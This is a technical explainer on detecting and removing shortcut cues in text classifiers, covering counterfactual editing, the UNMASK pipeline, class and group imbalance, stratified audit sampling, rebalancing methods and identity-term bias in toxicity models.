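*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) did this for gender in short biographies of attorneys and paralegals. One language model changed or removed every sign of the person's gender, and a second judged the result. Five automatic checks then verified that the text had changed, its gendered words fitted the edit, its length was similar, no profession word remained and no substitute job title had appeared. The researchers warn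 that a neutral version may not exist. A biography with "they" and an initial instead of a first name is unusual, so switching between two ordinary values can be a cleaner test.

Their analysis also gives a useful scale for the result. Suppose that a classifier has learned the training data's probabilities exactly, and that the cue is independent of the real evidence among texts with the same label. Switching the cue from value s′ to s then shifts the log-odds of label 1 by the same amount in every text:

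shift = λ(s) − λ(s′), where λ(s) = log [ P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0) ]

In one training set, 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men. Changing the person in a text from a man to a woman should therefore multiply the odds of "paralegal" by 19 × 19 = 361, enough to raise a probability of 5% to 95%. If the text already scores 99.9% for "paralegal", the same shift barely changes the probability, so the auditor should record log-odds as well as whether the label changed.

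Editing a suspected cue sometimes changes the correct label. Removing "not" can reverse a review's verdict, but replacing Spielberg's name does not affect it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes such cues by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would produce the label in question. Both are low for a director's name. Negation in natural language inference has low sufficiency but high necessity, so even a perfect classifier has to use it.

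If removing "not" changes a prediction, the classifier may be responding correctly to the change in meaning. The auditor should have someone label the edited texts without seeing the originals, and discard those whose label has changed. If few texts remain, the auditor can instead keep the cue and change the words around it, but this can make the text harder for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words although the second doesn't follow from the first. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. HANS also uses passives and phrases such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which are rare in MNLI, so some of the errors may come from difficulty with grammar.

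A language model asked to remove a cue often also corrects typos or tidies the style. To deal with this, Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite the text twice, first to remove the cue and then to put it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. They developed the method for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, but it needs only a numerical output.

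Suppose the classifier gives a review with a cue and several typos a 0.60 probability of being favourable. The first rewrite, without the cue or the typos, gets 0.55, and the second, with the cue but no typos, gets 0.75. The cue's estimated effect is 0.05 if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but 0.20 if we compare the two rewrites. The method assumes that the side changes are the same in both directions and that their effect adds to the cue's. The second assumption is probably safer for log-odds than for probabilities, which cannot rise above 1.

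### Inserting it and counting changed predictions

Deleting a cue may change few predictions even if the classifier uses it, because texts that contain the cue usually also contain real evidence for the label it predicts. Inserting the cue into texts with the opposite label tests its effect without that evidence.

In a hypothetical test, an auditor takes 500 unfavourable reviews that name no director and that the classifier labels correctly. Adding "Directed by Spielberg." changes 60 predictions to favourable. Adding the same sentence with a neutral name changes 12, because any new sentence can change the prediction for a borderline review. The auditor reports the difference, 48 reviews or 9.6 percentage points, as the effect of Spielberg's name. The inserted words must appear where such words normally would and must not express an opinion. "A Spielberg classic" would fail because "classic"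 is praise.

In a particularly clean version of this test, Matton and colleagues had six language models judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each solution ended with an opinion such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the training data, this sentence followed 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. They then tested the models on the same 2,600 solutions with different opinions attached. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

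| Opinions in the test | After training on the opinions | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 0.961 | 0.948 |
| Unrelated to correctness | 0.563 | 0.549 |
| Pattern reversed | 0.062 | 0.113 |

Only the added sentence differs between rows, so it must have caused the collapse. The last column shows that these models already followed the stated opinion before the researchers trained them. An auditor who tested only the trained versions would have wrongly blamed the training data for this behavior.

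### Retraining without it

The most demanding test is to remove the cue from the training data, or make it equally common with every label, and retrain the classifier. If the original used the cue, accuracy on the counterexamples should rise. The control is to retrain after removing a harmless word that is about as common. Both retraining runs need to be repeated with several random seeds because scores can vary widely. Three BERT classifiers that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on the same data averaged 9.5% on one part of HANS, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

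Retraining solves the problem of unnatural text, since the new classifier has learned from texts without the cue, but it can still rely on another cue. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains why with a simple model in which genuine and spurious features both predict the label. The training data doesn't distinguish the two kinds of feature, so removing one spurious feature doesn't prevent the classifier from using another. This happened with the Swedish parliament classifier, which relied on "moderate-led" after its developers had deleted party names. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that replacing words from an incomplete list can create new spurious correlations.

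If accuracy on the counterexamples doesn't improve, either the original classifier didn't use the cue or the new one uses a substitute. Highlights for the new classifier can help show which. Even a clear improvement is only indirect evidence about the original classifier, because the retrained classifier is a different model.

### UNMASK, from proposed rule to confirmed cue

UNMASK automates the search for cues and tests each one by editing texts. Ravuru and Srivastava ran it on 5,000 sentence pairs from MNLI as follows:

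1. GPT-4o reads small batches of examples without labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 candidates, and removing faulty rules and duplicates left 172.
2. Fisher's exact test checks each rule's association with each label on 70% of the examples, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The association must hold again in the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The ten best rules go forward, ranked by a mixture of odds ratio, coverage and precision.
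3. A screening test asks whether the classifier predicts the suggested label more often in the counterexample cohort than in texts without the cue.
4. GPT-4o edits the cue out of texts that contain it. The program reruns the rule to check that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited pair without knowing the intended answer. Failed edits go back with feedback.
5. A paired t-test compares the classifier's probability for the suggested label before and after each edit.

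If Δp is the change in probability for one pair, s the standard deviation of these changes and n the number of pairs, the test statistic is

t = mean(Δp) / (s / √n)

A rule counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the p-value is below 0.01. Pairing makes each text its own comparison, so differences between texts cancel out. The language models cost less than $10 per run.

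In the table, "first" and "second" refer to the two sentences of a pair. The average changes appear to be for BERT.

| Rule | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half of the words shared | Follows | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Follows | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
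| Negation word in second | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Second over 1.5 times as long as first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in first, "no" or "none" in second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in first, "never" or "always" in second | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
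| Opposed absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in first, "never", "none" or "no" in second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The paper's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", but in its results the figure belongs to a rule covering 21 negation words, including "never". The rule fires on 31.6% of contradictions and, calculating from its precision, on about 14% of other pairs. The odds are therefore 0.46 and 0.16, and their ratio is roughly 2.9. This calculation doesn't involve a classifier, so it can't show whether a classifier relies on "never" or ignores it.

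Removing the negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" in both models, which is evidence that both use the cue (t = −5.75 for BERT and −4.24 for RoBERTa in the runs reported in detail). The rule that pairs "there" or "is" with "no" has an odds ratio almost twice as high. BERT used it (t = −3.13), but RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed (t = −0.11).

The rule with the highest odds ratio is unconfirmed but could still be a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it, but they had only 27 edited pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points is about as large as for some confirmed rules. By their own calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

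A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the correct label had survived in 45 of 50 MNLI pairs and in 49 of 50 online comments from a second dataset. The five MNLI failures can matter because most shifted the correct label towards "neither", which would lower the probability of the suggested label even in a perfect classifier. If that probability fell by 50 points in a tenth of the edits and didn't change in the rest, the average would fall by 5 points and pass the 3-point threshold. RoBERTa's near-zero result on some of the same edits suggests that these label changes don't explain everything, but I would want people to provide the blind labels for any borderline cue.

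The edits also remove several cues at once. In a pair about temples in Nepal, GPT-4o deleted "all" and changed "neither" and "no one" to wording with "cannot" and "unknown". This removed four of the ten patterns, so the change in the prediction cannot be attributed to any one of them. "Cannot" is still a negation but is missing from the rule's list, so an edit can also understate how much a classifier relies on negation. The test had no control edit that rewrote a text but left the cue in place.

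On two sets of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the statistical stage selected ten rules each, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" or "stupid". Thirteen of the twenty had enough examples to test, and the edits confirmed none of them for BERT, with average changes under one point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, since such words are part of what the label means. BERT may still use "excellent", because an edit that must keep a review favourable leaves other praise in place or adds some, and the classifier can use that instead. The test is designed to find cues that can be separated from the label's meaning, and it correctly found none here, though with only one model and one seed.

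Researchers can also use the rules to group training examples when retraining a model to fix the problem. The method that worked best on HANS reweighted the examples and trained BERT alongside a small model given only the rules, so that BERT had less to gain from learning them. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa started higher, at 74.5%, and gained 4.08 points. Much of the gain is possible without UNMASK's elaborate search. Without reweighting, BERT reached 63.8% with UNMASK's rules and 60.5% with a simple list of the words most associated with each label, although the second figure comes from a single run.

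The second dataset, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and many of its cues are names of groups of people. Ravuru and Srivastava report worst-group accuracy over 16 groups, one for each combination of the two labels and eight identities. Retraining only the last layer on examples balanced by the rules raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier method that relied on people to label the groups had reached 70.1%, so the automatic rules did about as well.

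The edits confirmed all ten rules on this dataset. The largest effect was a 67-point drop for BERT, which came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Those words are reasonable evidence of toxicity, so not every confirmed rule is a shortcut.

### A control removal in an audit of tool outputs

*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that UNMASK lacks. It audits a language model that predicts whether a T-cell receptor, a molecule on immune cells, will bind to a given peptide, a short piece of protein. The model reads the sequences together with the written output of five analysis tools. It had an AUROC of 0.81 on peptides it had not seen in training, while a version without the tool outputs scored 0.49, so the model appears to use the biological evidence in those outputs successfully.

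The researchers first looked for text that predicted the label by itself by training simple logistic regressions on fragments of the tool outputs. The best result was 0.49 on all five outputs together, no better than guessing, but 0.64 on the third tool's output alone. The useful fragments came from a file name containing a molecular structure's identifier, whose first two digits predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.70. The other four outputs had obscured the signal, so searching only the full text would have missed it.

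They then replaced every identifier with a placeholder and ran the same model again. As a control, they did the same to the peptide sequences.

| Text given to the model | Replacements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.814 |
| Identifiers replaced | 50,778 | 0.497 |
| Peptide sequences replaced | 63,674 | 0.815 |
| Headings, tags and field names replaced | 3,582,603 | 0.519 |

The control made more replacements than the test without reducing performance, so placeholders alone cannot explain the collapse. The control also raises a concern about the model, which did equally well without the peptide sequence even though receptor binding depends on the peptide. The tool outputs may still have described the sequence indirectly, though.

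The identifier appeared in both the fifth tool's output and the file name. If the researchers had removed only the copy they first noticed, the model could have used the other one, and the cue would have looked harmless. The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake of changing too much. Replacing the headings and tags also reduced the model to near chance, but with 3.6 million replacements there is no way to tell whether it relied on a particular heading or the text had changed too much for it to classify. Liu and colleagues therefore treat that result as a sign of general sensitivity to format and base their conclusion on the two narrower removals.

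## How class imbalance creates and hides shortcuts

One label is often much rarer than the other. Suppose a company receives 10,000 staff messages, 200 of which report a safety incident. Some messages come through a web form, which adds the line "Submitted through the staff web form". Staff can use the form for anything but mostly use it for incidents. The line therefore appears in 160 of the 200 incident reports and in 98 of the other 9,800 messages, although it isn't part of what makes a message an incident report.

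Suppose a classifier uses only that line, answering "incident" when the line is present and "no incident" otherwise. Its accuracy is 98.62%, compared with 98% for always answering "no incident". It finds 160 of the 200 incidents, a recall of 80%, and 160 of its 258 alarms are correct, a precision of 62%. If the company withdraws the form and staff send the same reports by email, recall falls to zero, but anyone monitoring accuracy alone would see a drop of only 0.62 points, to 98%.

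### Imbalance between labels and imbalance within them

The company's data are unbalanced in two ways. Class imbalance concerns the labels: there are 49 ordinary messages for every incident report. Group imbalance concerns the cue within each label. Among incident reports, messages with the line outnumber those without it by 4 to 1, and among the rest, messages without it outnumber those with it by 99 to 1. *Change is Hard* (2023) defines spurious correlation and class imbalance as separate problems, and real datasets can have one without the other. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give the training counts for two of the datasets discussed earlier:

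| Dataset and cue | Label | With cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, mention of an identity | Toxic | 17,784 | 12,731 |
| CivilComments, mention of an identity | Not toxic | 90,337 | 148,186 |
| MNLI, negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| MNLI, negation in second sentence | Follows | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| MNLI, negation in second sentence | Neither | 1,992 | 66,630 |

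Label counts alone don't show which dataset has the stronger spurious cue. The three MNLI labels are equally common, yet 76% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions. In CivilComments, only 11.3% of comments are toxic, but mentioning an identity is a weaker cue, since 16.4% of comments that mention one are toxic, against 7.9% of the others.

### How a small class produces accidental cues

The web-form line really does go with incidents. A small class can also make irrelevant features look predictive, as Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, show with a simple calculation. Let there be n examples of the rare label and nk of the common one. A feature that has nothing to do with the label is present in each example with probability 1/2. It is present in all n rare examples with probability (1/2)^n, and absent from all of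 them with the same probability, so

P(same value in all n) = 2 × (1/2)^n = 2^(1−n)

Suppose a feature is unrelated to the label and equally likely to be present or absent in any text. With only one rare-class example, the feature is certain to have the same value in every example of that class. The probability falls to 1 in 16 with five examples and 1 in 512 with ten. Even so, among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about 20 would have the same value in all ten examples by chance.

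Examples of the common label can expose these accidents, because the feature appears in about half of them too. The observed share has a standard deviation of 0.5/√(nk), where nk is the number of common examples. With ten rare examples and ten common ones, that is 0.16, so the feature could easily appear in only 30% of the common examples and look informative. The standard deviation falls to 0.05 with 100 common examples and 0.016 with 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 helps much more than going from 100 to 1,000, since a feature present in 45% to 55% of the common examples already looks like a poor predictor.

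Hackstein and Bender give two further reasons why extra majority examples stop helping. Severe imbalance disrupts training and pulls the features a network learns towards the majority class. Also, some cues, such as copyright tags on pictures, rarely appear in the majority class, so few examples contradict them. Extra majority examples also can't weaken an association that isn't due to chance. If the company collected another 9,800 ordinary messages, about 98 would contain the web-form line, and the association would be as strong as before.

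The assumption that a feature is present half the time fits rare words poorly. A word that occurs in 1% of messages, whatever their label, will almost never appear in all ten incident reports. It has a 0.90 probability of being absent from all ten, but its absence doesn't help the classifier because it is also absent from 99% of the other messages.

Suppose 20,000 rare words each occur in exactly two of the company's messages, at random. About 20,000 × 0.02² = 8 of them will occur only in incident reports, and each will look like strong evidence of an incident. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* that with a large vocabulary and limited data, many words correlate with a label by accident. One such word affects few texts, but even a rare cue can do harm, since a name in 1% of the training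 reviews was enough to mislead the classifier of Eshuijs and colleagues.

### Experiments with extra majority examples

Hackstein and Bender tested their argument on images, not text. In the first experiment, a network learned to classify medical images from Camelyon17, a collection gathered at several hospitals. The cue was the hospital an image came from, and one hospital supplied 90% of the rare class and 10% of the common class. They fixed the rare class at 100 images and varied the size of the common class. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of label and hospital, was lowest with equal classes, rose at moderate imbalance and fell again at 30 to 1. At every ratio, only about ten images in the rare class lacked the cue, because the added images all went to the common class.

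The second experiment used Camelyon17 without the hospital cue and two tasks based on celebrity portraits. These are the F1 scores (%) of networks trained on batches with equal numbers from each class:

| Task | 100 rare, 1,000 common | 100 rare, 3,000 common | 200 rare, 2,000 common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 77.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| Male | 80.1 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
| Medical images | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.7 |

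On all three tasks, doubling both classes helped more than tripling the common one, even though it used fewer images. This fits the theory, but the same result would occur if the network simply learned more about the task from the extra examples of the rare class.

The researchers then tried a repair called counterfactual knowledge distillation. A program alters an image just enough to change the network's prediction, a teacher checks whether the correct label has also changed, and the network trains further on the corrected examples. With 100 rare and 1,000 common images, this raised F1 to 89.6, 88.1 and 92.0. However, the teacher was another network trained on better data, so part of the gain may come from that data rather than from removing shortcuts.

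In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to recognise spam emails. With one to ten spam examples, training on 1,750 legitimate emails worked better than training on only as many legitimate emails as spam. For the five best probes, it raised AUROC by 0.045 on average, and recall by 9 points when false positives were limited to 1% of legitimate emails. With 50 to 150 spam examples, the AUROC gain shrank to zero and the recall gain to 1.5 points.

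On text messages from a different source, the extra emails lowered recall in both ranges, by 3 and 6 points. A probe that had learned patterns specific to one email collection would behave this way, but Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test for shortcuts. Their gains show that extra majority examples can help when the rare class is tiny, but not whether they help by exposing accidental cues.

### What highlights, rationales and cohorts reveal

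In the company's data, the web-form classifier divides the messages as follows:

| Cohort | Messages | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, incident | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| No line, incident | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Line, no incident | 98 | 0 | 0% |
| No line, no incident | 9,702 | 9,702 | 100% |

The two cohorts with 0% accuracy make up 1.4% of the messages. Both are counterexamples to the rule that a message is an incident if it contains the line and not otherwise. The 98 false alarms contain the line but are not incidents. The 40 missed incidents, which matter more to the company, do not contain the line.

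Highlights reveal the shortcut only in the 258 messages that contain the line. Attribution methods usually score the words that are present, but the classifier misses an incident report because the line is absent. A faithful method gives every word in that report a score of zero, so any highlight is an arbitrary choice among ties. If the auditor averages the scores over all 10,000 messages, the line's score is close to zero because 97% of them don't contain it. The auditor should therefore group highlights by predicted label and start with the rare label.

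Only the 200 incident reports have human rationales. In the 160 that the classifier labels correctly, people would mark words such as "the forklift hit the rack", but the classifier's highlight falls on the form line, so the overlap is zero. In the 40 it misses, the rationales show that the reports contained evidence the classifier didn't use. Rationales can't help with the 98 false alarms because those reports have none, but the company needs to pay for only 200 markings.

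Comparing cohorts shows the whole failure if the auditor thinks to split the messages by the line and has enough labelled incidents in the smallest cell.

### Sampling messages for the audit

An auditor who draws 200 messages at random should expect about four incident reports, three of them with the line, and two false alarms. Nearly all the rest will be correct predictions whose highlights show nothing unusual. There is a 45% chance that every incident report in the sample contains the line. With 500 messages, the chance is still 13%.

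It is better to divide the messages into groups, called strata, and sample each separately. The auditor can label all 258 messages with the line, then a random 1,000 of the other 9,742. The second group should yield about four incidents. To estimate recall for the whole collection, each labelled message needs a weight equal to the number of messages it represents, which is 1 in the first group and 9.742 in the second:

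recall = 160 / (160 + 4 × 9.742) = 0.80

Without the weights, the auditor would calculate recall as 160/164, or 98%, and report that the classifier is excellent. Even the weighted estimate is rough. The Wilson interval for 4 incidents in 1,000 messages runs from 0.16% to 1.02%, which corresponds to 15 to 100 missed incidents in the whole group and a recall of 62% to 91%.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured how much stratified sampling helps on real text. The task was to find the few paragraphs about wages in a central bank's notes of its conversations with firms. The researchers divided the paragraphs into ten strata by the classifier's score and drew 60 from each, repeating this 1,000 times. Compared with random sampling, stratifying reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and that of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036.

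Importance sampling extends stratified sampling by giving each text its own probability of selection. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) describes it as generally more effective than stratifying, and *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) adapts it to rare categories and very small labelling budgets.

These methods often use the classifier's own scores to choose which messages to check, which is risky when the classifier has a shortcut. The web-form classifier gives all 9,742 messages without the line the same score, so stratifying by score would not help find the 40 missed incidents. A less extreme classifier might give those incidents the lowest scores of all, making them the least likely to be chosen.

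The auditor needs to find incidents without relying on the classifier, for example by using the company's accident log or a second classifier trained on messages with the line removed. Searching for words such as "injured" also works, but it favours obvious reports, and its results can't be weighted like a random sample.

Suppose the auditor finds all 40 and the classifier gets none right. Its true accuracy on reports of this kind could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. If its true accuracy were p, the probability of 40 errors in a row would be (1 − p)^40, which drops to 5% when p is about 7%. The conclusion still holds, because even 7% is far below the classifier's accuracy when the line was present, where it got 160 out of 160 right.

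A random sample of 500 messages should contain about two such reports, and getting both wrong would still be consistent with a true accuracy of up to 78%. Even forty examples are too few to measure a partial shortcut well. If the classifier got 24 of them right, the Wilson interval would run from 45% to 74%.

### Choosing a measure

The next table shows the same web-form classifier's scores on the original messages, on a test set with equal numbers of each label, and on the original messages after the company withdraws the form.

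| Measure | Original messages | 200 incidents, 200 others | Form withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 89.5% | 98.0% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | 62% | 99% | Undefined |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Balancing the test set raises the same classifier's precision from 62% to 99%, because it removes nearly all the negative examples, the only ones that can produce false positives. F1 rises too, so comparing F1 across test sets with different class proportions can mislead. In Verma's fake-news audit, changed class proportions and a badly placed threshold together explain most of one large drop in performance.

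AUROC doesn't depend on class proportions. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) checked this on about 1.8 million machine-written texts and 5,261 human ones. Reducing the machine-written texts to the number of human ones changed AUROC by at most 0.001 on average for two kinds of classifier and 0.018 for a third. But a stable measure can still hide a shortcut. The respectable-looking AUROC of 0.895 comes entirely from the form line.

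The remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for messages with and without the line. In this example it is 0.50 in both groups, no better than guessing. Unlike worst-group accuracy, AUROC needs no threshold, so it would also expose a classifier whose scores follow the line but whose threshold hides the effect. Recall is also worth splitting this way, since it is 100% with the line and 0% without it. Worst-group accuracy tends to be too low when groups are small, because it is the minimum of several noisy figures. The auditor should always report how many examples it is based on.

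### Whether rebalancing removes the shortcut

A developer who learns about the imbalance may try to balance the labels. LaBonte and colleagues compare three ways to do this. Subsetting discards examples of the common label until the labels are equally common. Upsampling shows the classifier examples of the rare label more often, and upweighting gives errors on them more weight in the training loss.

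None of these removes the web-form shortcut. Subsetting keeps 200 of the 9,800 ordinary messages, and only about two of those will contain the line, so the share of messages with the line that report incidents rises from 62% to 99%. Upsampling changes the training data in the same way. In a logistic regression with the line as its only feature, the line's coefficient would not change, because the odds of an incident are 396 times as high with the line as without it, both before and after balancing.

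LaBonte and colleagues found that balancing labels can also fail in practice. When they trained BERT on CivilComments for longer than usual with upsampling and upweighting, worst-group accuracy fell until it was no better than without balancing. They believe BERT overfits to the smallest group of toxic comments because it sees the same ones so often. Stopping training early seems to prevent the fall.

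Subsetting has a different weakness, which is that it can remove most of a small group within the common label, as it does with the 98 ordinary messages that contain the form line. The best method on CivilComments was a mixture that first cut the label ratio to 3 to 1 and then upsampled, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 77.6%.

Balancing the groups defined by cue and label addresses the shortcut directly. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) got its best results by balancing these groups, but found balancing labels a strong alternative when the cue is unannotated. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They trained BERT, then retrained only its last layer on held-out data, varying the group ratio in both sets from 1:20 to 1:1. Retraining tended to raise worst-group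 accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced by group than the original training data.

Equal groups are not always the best target, however. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Equalizing groups can also mean discarding most of the data. The company's smallest group has 40 messages, so four equal groups contain only 160 in total. The classifier then learns to recognize incidents from 80 reports instead of 200, which makes accidental cues more likely.

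Writing new examples with a language model avoids that loss but can introduce another cue. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o mini to write additional spam. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped the best probes about as much as doubling it with real spam, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. They suspect the probes began to learn the language model's style, which appeared only in the spam.

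Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can never remove every spurious correlation without removing what the classifier should learn. They start with four training texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier can still memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

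Balancing pairs of words as well, so that each pair is equally common with both labels, would leave nothing to learn from these four texts, because the pairs carry all the information. Labels in a dataset of longer texts also become unpredictable if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that partial balancing can remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones. They also argue that classifiers need some of these correlations as defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift.

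This is a strong argument against balancing everything, but it depends on counting any correlation between a word and a label as potentially spurious. A developer who balances one known cue that isn't part of the label's meaning loses no genuine evidence, and Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation. They make an exception for social biases, where defaults do harm. But the company's form might leave other traces, such as a "Location:" heading, that a retrained classifier could use instead.

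In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (July 2026), Chou and Hoang report a result that seems to contradict the case for balancing groups. They trained very small transformers, the type of network behind BERT, on sequences of five whole numbers. The correct label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer in training, then tested the networks on 2,048 sequences where it was always wrong. A network counted as successful if it labeled all of these correctly at any check during training.

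| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

The larger network did better when the shortcut was stronger. Chou and Hoang propose that it first learns the shortcut so well that the examples where the shortcut works stop producing any error, which they call shortcut saturation. Because training changes a network in response to its errors, the 10% of examples where the shortcut fails then dominate. In the larger network, these examples produced about 17 times as much training signal as the other 90%, which seems to push it towards the real rule. The one-layer network keeps relying on the shortcut, possibly because it lacks the capacity to learn both rules.

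"Imbalance" here means group imbalance, so the result doesn't support leaving a label rare. The 0% at the top of the table means that the network failed to learn the sum. It wasn't following a shortcut created by balanced data, because at 50% the largest number doesn't help predict the label. On an easier version of the task, the same network succeeded in every run with balanced data.

With a stronger penalty on large parameters, 21 of 30 runs succeeded at the 90% setting, but 15 of those later fell back. On a harder task with three labels, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer one. Chou and Hoang did not test text or any actual rebalancing method, and their evidence for the mechanism is correlational, so it would be unwise to leave a known shortcut in a text classifier's training data and hope for the same success.

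Invariant risk minimisation is an alternative to rebalancing. It trains a classifier on data from several environments in which the cue's association with the label differs, and penalises the classifier for relying on associations that aren't stable across them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested the method on text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. It rejected shortcuts that arose from the label itself, from a common cause and from the selection of examples. It still worked when the environments differed little and as the researchers added more wrong labels. Cues with a meaning of their own were harder to reject, and the strength of the penalty needed careful adjustment.

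The company could use two environments, messages from before it introduced the form and messages from after. This would require no new labels if it had already labelled both periods.

Matton and colleagues leave the training data unchanged and classify each text by combining a model's predictions on edited versions of it. In some of their comparisons, this method did better than training on data balanced for the shortcut. They suggest it did so because it uses two sources of information about the label, while balanced training uses only one.

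## Audits of toxic comments and hospital notes

Toxic comments and next-day hospital discharges are both rare in their datasets, and both tend to occur with a few telltale words. In toxicity data, these words are names of groups, such as "gay" and "muslim", and researchers have audited classifiers for them since 2017. In hospital notes, they are words about going home, which a team in California audited for in November 2026.

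### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools to combat online abuse, trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. People had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

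To find out why, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, listed 51 identity terms by hand and counted them in the training data. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last follows from Bayes' rule, if 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in their test set:

P(toxic | term) = P(term | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(term)

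| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Implied share of comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The frequencies are rounded, so the last column is rough. It implies that about 640 training comments contained "gay" and only about 270 of those were harmless, so the network had few examples from which to learn that the word alone does not make a comment toxic.

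Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the terms harmlessly, until text containing each term was no more likely to be toxic than text overall. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. They assumed the article text was harmless, and a check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were. As a control, they trained another network with 4,620 random article passages instead.

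For ground truth they generated 77,000 sentences from templates such as "I hate all" or "I am a", followed by an identity term. Half were toxic by construction. Grouping the sentences by term produced cohorts that differed only in the term, and the researchers added up how far each term's false positive rate (FPR_t) was from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

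| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Targeted passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUROC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUROC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

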